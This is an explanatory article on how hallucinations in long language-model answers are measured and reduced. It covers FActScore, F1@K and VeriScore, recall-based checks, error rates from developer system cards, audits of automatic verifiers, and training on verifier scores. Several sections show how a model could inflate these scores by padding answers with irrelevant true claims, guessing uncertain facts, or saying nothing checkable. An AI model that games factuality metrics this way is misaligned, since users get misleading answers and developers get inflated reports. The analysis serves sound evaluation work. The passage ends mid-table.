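If a model can detect errors better than it can fix them, it could decline to answer instead. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained small models to draft an answer, question it, answer again, and abstain if the two answers conflict. On trivia questions, one version of this training cut Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to 9.7%, while correct answers fell from 77.0% to 74.3%. A simpler method that abstains when repeated samples disagree did almost as well on this model, with 11.3% wrong and 74.0% correct. On some other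 models, the simpler method abstained far more often and lost many correct answers. All the questions had short answers, so the result doesn't show whether a model could learn to leave doubtful claims out of a biography.

None of these tests repeats the biography experiment on a current model. They suggest that self-questioning alone helps little when the model lacks the fact, but it is still uncertain how useful it is for deleting claims from long answers.

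### Answering the questions with search

Search can supply facts that the model lacks. In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) had GPT-4o mini correct news summaries from a dataset built by altering names and relationships. They varied the source of the answers to the verification questions. They also tested RARR, a similar procedure whose prompts include worked examples.

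In the table, quality is a language model's rating out of 100. Contradiction is the average probability, according to an entailment model, that the corrected summary contradicts a correct one.

| Source of the answers | Chain-of-verification: quality | Contradiction | RARR: quality | Contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's memory | 50 | 42% | 65 | 40% |
| DuckDuckGo snippets | 47 | 41% | 60 | 40% |
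| Google snippets | 56 | 34% | 67 | 32% |
| Bing snippets | 49 | 35% | 69 | 35% |
| The original article | 70 | 18% | 75 | 19% |

Adding search helps only if it finds the right evidence. The original article helped far more than any search engine, and DuckDuckGo was no better than memory. On a separate factual accuracy rating, RARR scored slightly higher from memory (62) than with any search engine (49 to 60).

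The revision step also caused problems. One altered summary called the media company Ozy "triumphant" and "thriving". Chain-of-verification corrected this, but its new version said that the company's chief executive had been arrested and then that there was no information about the arrest. RARR's version stayed close to the original wording. Twenty-five people rated summaries corrected with Bing, giving RARR's an average of 0.68 out of 1 and chain-of-verification's 0.54.

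A more controlled design limits what the model may rewrite. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that drafts an answer without documents, then compares each claim about the guidelines with five retrieved passages. The system labels each of these claims supported, refuted or unverifiable and records the passage and the reason. It automatically labels claims about the individual patient unverifiable. Each rewrite must be traceable to specific refuted claims.

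However, a model that must supply a passage for every claim may attach irrelevant evidence to one because the format requires a citation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that retrieve documents as they work, describes this failure.

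## Turning verdicts into a score

After judging every claim in an answer, a checker combines the verdicts into a score. The arithmetic is simple, but the result can depend heavily on choices such as the evidence source and the target number K. Amatya and colleagues found that each of these two choices changed scores more than any of the five training methods they compared.

### FActScore and its assumptions

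The FActScore of an answer is its factual precision:

> FActScore of one answer = S / T

An answer's score is the share of its claims that the evidence source supports. A model's FActScore is the average of these scores over all the prompts it answered, so long and short answers count equally. If evidence supports 1 of 2 claims in one answer and 40 of 50 in another, the model's FActScore is 65%, although evidence supports 79% of all its claims. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 instead gives a percentage of claims across all responses, so long answers count for more.

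Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind their formula:

- Nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim.
- Every claim is equally important.
- The pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

Graders can usually tell easily whether a source supports a claim about a birthplace, but praise is harder to judge. PerplexityAI wrote that the actor Chadwick Boseman's achievements would prove as heroic as those of his characters. Wikipedia has nearly the same words, but as a quotation from a journalist. Graders could disagree about whether the quotation supports the claim or only shows what the journalist thought. Min and colleagues classed 5 of 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims as subjective. Two people grading the same biographies agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI.

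Conflicting sources make the score depend on what the search returns. If one page gave Tolvik's birth year as 1908 and another gave 1911, her biography would score 80% or 70%, depending on which page the verifier used. Min and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because it is fairly consistent, and they warn against using FActScore with sources that often conflict. However, Song and colleagues' labelers rarely found such conflicts in the web search results they checked.

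Equal importance is the hardest assumption to defend. Suppose an answer about a medicine makes ten claims and one is false. It scores 90% whether the false claim is the dose or the middle name of the chemist who discovered the drug, but only the wrong dose could hurt someone. A checker could give each claim a weight:

> weighted precision = total weight of supported claims / total weight of all claims

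If the dose is weighted 10 and the other nine claims 1 each, the answer with the wrong dose scores 47% and the one with the wrong middle name scores 95%. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the chemist's biographer might choose different ones. Equal weighting isn't neutral either, because splitting a statement into more claims than necessary gives it extra weight. OpenAI uses a coarser approach, sorting errors into major and minor.

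### Combining precision with recall

Precision doesn't reflect how much an answer says. Min and colleagues' automatic checker gave two open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, precision scores of about 40%. But Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 facts, of which about 7 were supported and 10 unsupported, while Vicuna's averaged 46, of which about 18 were supported and 27 unsupported.

F1@K, which Wei and colleagues introduced with SAFE and Song and colleagues adopted for VeriScore, also takes the number of supported claims into account:

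> P = S / T
>
> R = min(1, S / K)
>
> F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at K, where K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so perfect precision can't make up for very low recall. A model's VeriScore is its average F1@K over all answers in a domain.

The table shows four versions of Tolvik's biography with K set to 10.

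| Version | Supported claims | Precision | Recall at 10 | F1@10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only two true claims | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Original without the fabrications | 7 of 7 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Original plus ten true remarks about Norway | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

F1@K correctly penalizes the very short version, which has perfect precision. But it ranks the padded biography, which still contains all three fabrications, above the one with none. The remarks about Norway raise recall because the formula counts supported claims regardless of their subject.

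F1@K can also reward guessing. As long as an answer has no more than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to:

> F1@K = 2S / (T + K)

Suppose a new claim has probability p of being supported. If the answer has fewer than K supported claims, adding the new one raises the expected score whenever p is greater than S / (T + K), which is half the current F1@K. For the original biography, that threshold is 35%, so stating as fact that Tolvik had once worked in Bergen would raise the expected score even if the claim had only a 40% chance of being supported. Once the answer has K supported claims, adding another claim helps only if p is greater than the share of the answer's existing claims that are supported.

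### Who sets K

Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims per answer across all the models they tested. K was 26 for biographies and 11 for prompts that users had shared from ChatGPT conversations. A model's score therefore depends partly on which other models are in the comparison.

Amatya and colleagues measured this effect by scoring the same responses with K values taken from different groups of models. For biographies, K ranged from 5 to 29, and the untrained Llama model's F1@K fell from 0.442 to 0.331 as K rose. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of general fact-seeking requests, K ranged from 7 to 24 and the score fell from 0.684 to 0.574. The lowest K values came from a group that included five versions of a model trained with FAITH, which made its answers very short.

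The order of the models hardly changed, but conclusions about small differences did. Adding one more training run to the group raised K for biographies from 20 to 23, and FactGRPO's one significant improvement was no longer significant. Amatya and colleagues therefore kept K fixed.

A fixed K can still be a poor fit. FactAlign used K = 100. When Amatya and colleagues retested its starting model, the answers averaged 31 supported claims out of 46, and F1@100 was 0.41. With K = 20, an answer with those counts would score about 0.80.

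Whatever the value of K, a model loses points if it writes too little to reach it. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 8.6 sentences per response and had an average VeriScore of 43.5, while another averaged 16 sentences and scored 56.0. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to the shorter responses, and say it is debatable whether longer responses are always better. There is little reason to prefer a longer response when a question needs only a date.

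### Answers without claims, and refusals

If an answer contains no claims, its precision is zero divided by zero, so the checker needs a rule for scoring it. Amatya and colleagues counted such answers as zero, which gave the FAITH model a precision of 0.101 on Alpaca-Fact. Leaving them out raised its precision to 0.781, well above the untrained model's 0.618. The ratio of 0.101 to 0.781 implies that only about 13% of the FAITH model's answers contained any claims.

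Scoring answers with no checkable claims as zero penalizes a model for writing a poem when the user asked for one, but leaving them out inflates the score of a model that rarely says anything checkable. F1@K is harder to inflate this way because a very short answer has low recall even if its one claim is true. The FAITH model scored only 0.012 on F1@K.

Refusals raise a similar problem. FActScore leaves them out, and ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies in Min and colleagues' study. The table shows scores recalculated from the share of each label reported in the study. The last row, which leaves irrelevant claims out of the total, is approximate because it is calculated from averages rather than individual answers.

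| Scoring rule | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore as published | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Refusals count as zero | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |
| Irrelevant claims left out | 49.5% | 64.5% | 85.4% |

Counting refusals as zero halves ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT, which almost never declined. In other comparisons, the treatment of refusals decides which model wins. Kalai and colleagues give an example from a short-answer test. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. Over all questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but of the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right and o4-mini 24%.

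Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside FActScore. That seems better than combining the three into one number, since readers differ in how much a wrong answer harms them.

### Irrelevant claims

Checkers treat irrelevant claims in at least three ways, and the padded biography of Tolvik shows how much this matters:

- VeriScore counts the ten remarks about Norway as supported, so precision is 17/20, or 85%.
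- Min and colleagues' human graders would label the remarks irrelevant. FActScore keeps such claims in the total but doesn't count them as supported, so precision is 7/20, or 35%.
- OpenAI's grader for GPT-5 lists only claims relevant to the prompt, so precision is 7/10, or 70%.

Only OpenAI's rule gives the padded biography the same precision as the original. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, so leaving out its irrelevant claims raises its score by about 14 points, as the table above shows.

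Amatya and colleagues added a relevance filter to VeriScore, using a language model to label each claim. For the methods that wrote long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. The size of the drop suggests that they stopped counting irrelevant claims as supported but kept them in the total, as FActScore does. Removing those claims from both counts would probably have lowered precision much less. The filter also removes some relevant claims, which exaggerates the effect. Even so, it found filler claims in 36% to 46% of the biographies from each long-answer method.

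Relevance is also partly a matter of judgment. "Bergen is a port" could be padding in Tolvik's biography or could help explain why she studied ships' hulls.

Penalizing length directly can also discourage padding. HealthBench Professional, which grades medical answers against a list of criteria, can reward long answers because they have more chances to meet the criteria. In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI therefore subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. GPT-5.5's responses averaged 3,818 characters, and the adjustment lowered its score from 57.2 to 51.8. This method requires no judgment about relevance, but it penalizes useful detail as much as filler.

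### Measuring completeness directly

Recall at K doesn't show whether an answer includes the facts a reader needed. To measure that, a checker needs a reference list of facts that a good answer should contain:

> recall = reference facts covered by the answer / all reference facts

Suppose the list for Tolvik has ten facts: the seven that her biography gets right, her birth in 1911, a patent, and a job running a laboratory. The biography's recall is 70%, and adding remarks about Norway doesn't change it.

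The difficulty is matching facts that the reference answer and the model's answer express differently. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) gives the example of a question about directors who influenced European cinema between 1930 and 1970. The reference answer lists Federico Fellini, Jean-Luc Godard, Ingmar Bergman and Ryszard Bolesławski. The model's answer calls Fellini "Il Maestro" and spells Bolesławski's name "Boleslavsky". It mentions Godard only as an inspiration for another director, and the Bergman it discusses is Ingmar's son. A program that looked for matching names would find Godard and Bergman and miss the other two. It would misjudge all four directors but still report the correct recall of 50%, because the model's answer does include two of the four.

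LongRecall matches the facts in stages:

1. It splits the answer into facts of about the same size as those in the reference, replacing pronouns with names.
2. For each reference fact, it selects facts from the answer with similar wording. A language model then decides whether one of them, or several together, entail the reference fact.
3. If none do, the system selects facts with similar meanings and asks the model again. A reference fact that still has no match counts as missing.

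Selecting likely matches first avoids many comparisons. Even ten facts can be combined in 1,023 ways, and any combination might cover a reference fact. A simpler method is to give a model the reference and the answer and ask it to judge completeness in one step, but Ardestani and colleagues warn that the model often matches parts of the reference to themselves instead of to the answer. They report that LongRecall estimated recall more accurately than this method or word matching on three sets of questions.

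Those questions already came with reference answers, an average of 13 per question in one set. Most requests to a chatbot have no such list, and people may disagree about what belongs on one for an open question. Recall also doesn't penalize fabrications. Tolvik's biography scores 70% with or without the invented medal, so recall needs to be reported alongside precision.

### What developers report

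OpenAI's system cards report how often its models make factual errors in ordinary answers, but the measures vary from card to card. The August 2025 card for GPT-5 is unusually informative because it gives three figures for prompts typical of ChatGPT use.

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
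| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Counting correct claims helps show whether a model became more accurate by making fewer claims. The share of claims with errors was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, but gpt-5-main also made 13% fewer correct claims per response. For gpt-5-thinking, the share of claims with errors was 65% lower than for o3, and the number of correct claims was only 6% lower.

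For public test prompts, the card gives only error rates. According to a *Nature* article quoted by Human Progress, without web access, GPT-5 got 1.4% of claims about people or places wrong, compared with 1.1% for the older GPT-4o. The rates alone don't show whether GPT-4o knew more or made fewer and safer claims, or how many claims the grader marked "unsure". A 1% error rate would be less reassuring if another 10% of claims were marked "unsure".

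Rates from different cards may not be comparable even for the same model. According to Aigazine, a news site, the GPT-5.2 card reports that GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of responses. The GPT-5 card gave 4.5% and 4.8%. If Aigazine's figures are right, the claim-level rate fell by three quarters while the response-level rate rose by half, so OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grader, the way of counting claims or the model itself.

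In its GPT-5.2 announcement, OpenAI says responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. That could mean a fall from 10% to 7% or from 1% to 0.7%. The comparison used the highest reasoning setting with search turned on, so users may see different results with other settings.

The number of claims per response also affects the comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. According to a newsletter by karozieminski, OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.5's claims were right about 23% more often, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error because they included more facts. The 23% probably refers to a drop in errors, since a 23% rise in correct claims would mean that at least 18% of GPT-5.4's claims were wrong. If errors are independent of one another, responses with about a quarter more claims would explain the difference between the two figures.

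Some developers report figures from short questions rather than long answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarizes results from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview. On one test of hard questions, the model answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. These figures separate errors from refusals, but they don't show how many claims the model would invent in a long biography.

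The GPT-6 Astra card reports how often a response contains any error, and how often it repeats the flagged error, in conversations where users had flagged one. Both rates count responses rather than individual claims, and OpenAI warns that they overstate how often the model makes errors in ordinary use because the conversations are difficult cases.

The launch announcement also gave a hallucination rate for Astra, which changed twice within about a day. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while the figure for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version and test setup.

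Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items for OpenAI's internal hallucination test. Without that number, readers can't tell how much of a change might be due to chance. If the 4.2% came from 500 independent items, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2.4% to 6.0%, compared with about 3.8% to 4.6% for 10,000 items.

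## How often the verdicts are right

A checker can get a model's average score right while many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Suppose it wrongly approves Maren Tolvik's Sørland Medal and wrongly rejects her teaching in Trondheim. Her biography still scores 70%, which is correct, but anyone who edited it using the verdicts would keep a fabrication and delete a true claim. Two formulas show the difference:

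> error in the score = (wrong approvals − wrong rejections) / all claims
>
> share of wrong verdicts = (wrong approvals + wrong rejections) / all claims

For this biography, the score is exactly right even though 20% of the verdicts are wrong. Someone comparing models mainly needs an accurate score, while someone reading a single answer needs the individual verdicts to be right.

### How mistakes cancel in FActScore

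In 2023 Min and colleagues reported that FActScore had an error rate below 2%, meaning the gap between the checker's average score for a model and the human graders' average. They also measured how well the checker found individual unsupported claims, using F1, which is high only if most of the claims it flags are unsupported and it misses few unsupported claims. The table gives both measures for two sets of biographies, with the error in percentage points and F1 out of 100.

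| Verifier | ChatGPT: error in average | ChatGPT: F1 | PerplexityAI: error in average | PerplexityAI: F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 8.3 | 45.0 | 21.5 | 25.7 |
| LLaMA with passages | 17.1 | 61.9 | 0.1 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA ensemble | 0.4 | 70.5 | 9.9 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 6.8 | 80.2 | 0.8 | 65.8 |
| ChatGPT ensemble | 4.7 | 77.8 | 8.7 | 60.8 |

For ChatGPT's biographies, random guessing came closer to the average human score than LLaMA with passages did, because guessing gives 50% and the human score happened to be 58.3%.

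LLaMA with passages almost exactly matched the human average for PerplexityAI, so it probably flagged about as many claims as the human graders did. But its F1 was only 51.1. If it did flag about as many claims, about half of its flags were wrong, and it missed about half of the unsupported claims.

ChatGPT was the best judge of single claims, but most of its mistakes were approvals of unsupported claims, which raised the average. The LLaMA ensemble made more mistakes, but on biographies written by ChatGPT they went in both directions and canceled out.

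No single verifier kept its error below 2% for all three chatbots. The LLaMA ensemble stayed below 2% for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but not for PerplexityAI, where LLaMA or ChatGPT with passages alone did much better. A developer testing a new model can't know which verifier will suit it without the human grading that the checker is supposed to replace. Min and colleagues recommend running two versions and reporting how closely their scores agree.

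In a small test outside biographies, ChatGPT summarized ten research papers on language processing. The checker gave the summaries 73.6%, and human graders gave them 66.2%.

### Ranking models

A checker that is wrong by about the same amount for every model can still rank the models correctly. Both versions that Min and colleagues recommend put the three chatbots in the right order, but the LLaMA ensemble shrank PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT from 13.2 points to 2.9.

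The two versions also scored new biographies by 12 models and by human writers, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99. Nobody graded these biographies by hand, so the correlation measures agreement between the versions rather than their accuracy. The models were also easy to rank because they differed widely in quality. StableLM, for example, scored 17%, less than half the score of Alpaca or Vicuna.

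Rankings of models with similar scores are less stable. Amatya and colleagues had two language models grade the same short answers to TruthfulQA. Replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b changed up to a third of the labels. The models trained with FactGRPO and FAITH came last under both graders, by a wide margin. The FactAlign model came first under GPT-4o and the FLAME model came first under gpt-oss-120b, but the two were within two points of each other both times.

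A ranking of models on one kind of question may not hold on another, even with the same checker. When Song and colleagues compared 16 models, GPT-4o had a VeriScore of 56.7 on biographies and a small Mistral model had 30.0. On prompts that users had shared from ChatGPT conversations, the Mistral model scored 54.8 and GPT-4o 51.5. Each score comes from only 50 prompts, so the Mistral model's small lead may be due to chance, but the 27-point gap on biographies had clearly disappeared.

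### How often people agree with each other

People disagree about whether evidence supports a claim, which limits how well human labels can measure a checker's accuracy. If two careful graders give the same label to 90% of claims, a checker that matches one of them 90% of the time may be as accurate as the test can detect.

For ChatGPT's biographies, Min and colleagues' graders agreed on 90% of the labels, a rate between those for the other two chatbots. Of the disagreements the researchers examined, about a fifth were plain mistakes, and in about 70% either label was defensible. For instance, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", but according to its text, someone else had invented the metal detector decades before Fischer patented one. Graders could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the article supports the claim that he was an inventor.

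Web evidence raises similar problems. Song and colleagues gave 50 of their 320 claims to all three annotators. All three agreed on 82% of these claims, and two agreed on another 14%. They disagreed about a claim that people can choose traits such as eye color, which one annotator called inconclusive because the search results indicated only that they potentially could. Each annotator gave a different label to a claim about a woman whose name several people shared.

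### The audit of 300 claims

A more recent test, from October 2026, used the 300 items in which Amatya and colleagues had found 24 non-claims. The items came from six models, 50 from each. The same two researchers also judged whether evidence supported each claim, without seeing VeriScore's verdict. For each claim they saw the sentence it came from, the neighboring sentences and up to ten search results. They could answer "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell", and the last two count as unsupported.

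The table gives raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Who is compared | Claims | Agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriScore and the first annotator | 261 | 80% | 0.58 |
| VeriScore and the second annotator | 289 | 75% | 0.49 |
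| The two annotators | 261 | 78% | 0.50 |
| VeriScore and both annotators, where they agreed | 203 | 84% | 0.65 |

The first three rows show that VeriScore agreed with each annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, which was on 78% of claims. The 84% makes VeriScore look more reliable than a person, but it is a less fair comparison because it leaves out every claim on which the annotators disagreed, and those were probably the hardest.

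VeriScore's approvals were much more reliable than its rejections. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. Suppose it checks 100 claims and rejects 40:

- Of the 60 claims it accepts, about 2 are unsupported.
- Of the 40 claims it rejects, about 14 are supported.

VeriScore would therefore catch 26 of the 28 unsupported claims, but more than a third of its flags would be wrong. It would report a precision of 60%, compared with about 72% according to the annotators.

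These rates are rough. The reported percentages imply that VeriScore had rejected only about 80 of the 203 claims, and with a sample that small, the true figure could be from about 55% to 75%. The sample also contained more irrelevant claims than normal answers do, because Amatya and colleagues drew equally from relevant and irrelevant ones.

Because the annotators could use only the evidence they were given, the audit tests whether that evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. It can't detect cases where the search missed relevant evidence, so the share of true claims among VeriScore's rejections could be higher than 35%.

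Missing context may explain some of the wrong rejections. The annotators saw the sentences around each claim, while VeriScore's verifier receives only the claim and the search results. A claim that is vague on its own may have been clear to the annotators.

The annotators also judged the biography claims against Wikipedia passages. When they agreed with each other, they confirmed 76% of the automatic approvals and 78% of the rejections. The verifier's approvals were therefore less reliable with short Wikipedia extracts than with VeriScore's web search, where nearly all of them were correct.

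### Flags on accurate answers

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many claims in an answer are unsupported. In the 100-claim example, VeriScore wrongly rejects 14 of the 72 supported claims, or about 19%, and wrongly accepts about 6% of the unsupported ones. The table applies these two rates to answers with different shares of unsupported claims.

| Supported claims out of 100 | Correct flags | Wrong flags |
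| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 47 | 10 |
| 72 | 26 | 14 |
| 95 | 5 | 18 |

In the most accurate answer, nearly four out of five flags are wrong, even though the checker judges claims just as well. This is because the answer has few unsupported claims to find and many supported ones to reject by mistake. The rates would change in practice, since a model that makes few errors may also state facts that are easier to confirm. Still, a flag on a strong model's answer is better treated as a reason to check the claim again than as proof of fabrication.

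The same mistakes make models look more alike than they are. At these error rates, a real difference of 10 points in precision appears as about 7 points.

### How accurate the relevance filters are

Amatya and colleagues also had the annotators judge whether each claim was relevant to the prompt. Their automatic filter for irrelevant claims matched the annotators' shared label on 86% of 224 claims. It was right on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

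If the filter removes 20 claims from an answer, about 9 of them probably should have stayed. The annotation rules may make the filter look better than it is, because they required annotators to choose "irrelevant" when unsure.

SAFE's relevance check made similar mistakes in a small test by Song and colleagues. It removed 11% of 211 claims from five texts, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. In an answer about what beautifully decorated castles looked like inside, for example, SAFE removed the dates when Castello Maniace in Sicily was built, although the answer had offered that castle as an example. The other 42% were tautologies or not claims at all, so a better splitter would not have extracted them.

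### SAFE and human graders

Wei and colleagues argued in 2024 that SAFE was more accurate than human graders. They compared its verdicts with Min and colleagues' human labels for about 16,000 biography claims and found that the two agreed on 72%. They then checked 100 of the disagreements themselves, with full internet access, and judged SAFE right in 76 and the human label right in 19.

If every verdict they agreed on was correct, SAFE was right on about 93% of the claims and the human graders on about 77%. Both figures are upper limits, because the researchers re-examined only disagreements and would have missed any error that SAFE and the graders both made.

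SAFE also had access to more evidence than the human graders, because it searched Google while they were told to use only Wikipedia and to mark anything missing from it as "not supported". A grader who correctly followed those instructions could mark a true fact "not supported" and be counted as wrong once the researchers checked it against the whole web. Some of SAFE's wins may therefore reflect its wider evidence rather than better judgment.

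Wei and colleagues called the human graders crowd workers, which somewhat understates their qualifications. Min and colleagues hired freelancers who listed fact-checking as a skill, gave them a two-hour qualification test, and paid them $15 to $25 an hour. The freelancers still made mistakes, usually when the information was on another page. For example, one missed that the cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed, which appears in a table on the England team's page.

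The comparison included no specialists, so beating these graders doesn't show that SAFE can match one. A historian or a doctor may notice an error that a freelancer using Wikipedia would miss.

### Accuracy by kind of question

Wan and colleagues tested their own checker, FaStfact, on a wider range of questions. Ten people reviewed 400 answers from four models, saw FaStfact's verdict on each claim, and said whether they agreed. The middle column of percentages below shows how often the exact labels matched. The last column shows how often they matched when refuted claims, conflicting evidence and missing evidence are treated as one label, as they are in FaStfact's score.

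| Questions | Claims supported, according to people | Same exact label | Same label for scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 46% | 68.7% | 87.5% |
| General questions (Factcheck-Bench) | 74% | 77.8% | 91.8% |
| Concepts and objects (LongFact) | 85% | 88.8% | 93.4% |
| Specialist questions (ExpertQA) | 86% | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Open questions and essays (HelloBench) | 89% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

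FaStfact agreed with people least often on biographies. Differences in the share of supported claims explain much of this. A checker that approved everything would match people on about 86% of the specialist claims but only 46% of the biography claims. FaStfact's agreement was higher than this baseline by about 9 points on specialist questions and 41 on biographies.

Reviewers probably also agreed more often because they could see the verifier's verdicts and read its reasoning, and accepting a verdict is easier than reaching one independently. Amatya and colleagues' annotators, who saw no verdicts, agreed with VeriScore less often, although the checkers and claims also differed.

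The high figure for specialist questions doesn't show that the answers were correct. When FaStfact had retrieved evidence, the reviewers had to ignore any outside knowledge that contradicted it. For example, a reviewer who knew a treatment was outdated would still have had to accept a claim that an old web page supported.

FaStfact's final scores are another example of errors cancelling out in an average. Wan and colleagues use a version of F1@K in which the target number of claims comes from human annotation of each answer. Across all the questions, FaStfact's average was 0.780 and the human average was 0.792. But FaStfact scored biographies much too high, at 0.677 instead of 0.522, and open questions and essays much too low, at 0.774 instead of 0.889. A developer using it to compare a model's performance on these two groups would therefore greatly underestimate the gap between them.

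Rare subjects are difficult for both models and checkers. Human graders in Min and colleagues' study found that Wikipedia supported about 80% of ChatGPT's claims about the best-known people but only 16% of those about the most obscure. Most rejections of claims about obscure people would therefore be correct. But the few true claims are more likely to lack evidence, so a checker may reject the facts that readers would have the most trouble finding elsewhere.

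Long assertions often need evidence from many documents, and some also require judgment. Song and colleagues examined a sample of 80 claims and found that the supported ones read like an encyclopedia and closely matched a search result. One unsupported claim was that Germany is keeping its competitive edge in a changing world, which a verifier could only check after deciding what counts as a competitive edge.

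Some of these claims may have no agreed answer to compare a checker's verdict with. In Song and colleagues' study, the three annotators each chose a different label for the claim that a championship win had "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation.

### How stronger verifiers have changed the results

Better verifiers have clearly improved verdicts on single claims, and model size was not the only reason. In Min and colleagues' tests on biographies written by ChatGPT, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that was not trained to follow instructions got an F1 of 42.1. A 7-billion-parameter version with that training scored 61.9, and ChatGPT scored 80.2.

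LLaMA also did worse when it had to answer a question about the claim than when it had to say whether the claim was true or false. One reason is that a question about someone's job, such as Katherine Ryan's, can have several right answers.

By 2024 the best verifiers could check claims on many topics against web evidence, but they were still worse at identifying unsupported claims than supported ones. On Song and colleagues' 320 human-labeled claims, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.84 for supported claims and 0.73 for unsupported ones. Labeling every claim as supported would have given an F1 of 0.71 for supported claims, and labeling every claim as unsupported would have given 0.62 for unsupported ones. A small Llama model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts reached an overall F1 of 0.84, so a good verifier no longer had to be large or expensive.

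No test has compared verifiers from 2023 to 2026 on the same claims with the same evidence, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The typical mistake seems to have changed, however. In 2023, ChatGPT mostly erred by approving unsupported claims. In the 2026 audit, judging by the reported rates, VeriScore wrongly rejected claims several times as often as it wrongly approved them. Part of the change may come from VeriScore's instructions, which require evidence for every part of a claim. A strict verifier is less likely to approve fabrications, but it also makes good answers look worse than they are.

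Scores for single answers remain imprecise even with a recent verifier. VeriScore's were off by an average of 9 points in Liu, Thoma and Rettinger's test. Some of that error may come from mistakes in the human labels. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 PerplexityAI claims that their graders had marked as unsupported and found 3 labeled incorrectly. A verifier that judges such a claim correctly is marked wrong. OpenAI's staff had the same problem when they compared their grader with people. Measuring the best current verifiers will therefore require more careful labels, with someone rechecking the disagreements and a sample of the verdicts on which everyone agreed.

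## Training models on a checker's verdicts

A checker that is often wrong about individual claims can still guide training, as long as it usually gives higher scores to more accurate answers. Researchers first used checkers to rank stored answers. Since 2025 they have also used checkers to score answers the model writes during training.

### Ranking stored answers

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called FactTune. A small Llama model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and FActScore scored every biography. In each pair about the same person, the higher-scoring biography became the preferred answer. Ten biographies make 45 pairs per person, so this gave up to 13,320 pairs without human labels.

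The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that adjusts the model to lower this loss:

> loss = −log σ( β log[π(a) / π₀(a)] − β log[π(b) / π₀(b)] )

Here a is the preferred answer and b is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model. The loss falls when a becomes more likely relative to b.

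A second version of FactTune uses question-based scoring, so it needs no documents. A Llama model answers a question about each claim 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group with the same meaning. The score measures how consistent the model's answers are, even if they contradict the claim. If 15 of 20 answers put Maren Tolvik's birth in 1911, the false claim that she was born in 1908 still scores 0.75.

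Compared with Llama-2-Chat, a version of Llama 2 trained on human preferences, FactTune cut the error rate by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) changed these figures to 53% and 50% in the conference version. The same checker, FActScore, ranked the training answers and measured the results, so some of the gain may be specific to that checker.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that the effect of training depends on where the preferred answers come from. A model that can look things up writes better biographies, so these seem like good training examples. The table shows the results of training Llama-2 7B on them.

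| Training | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
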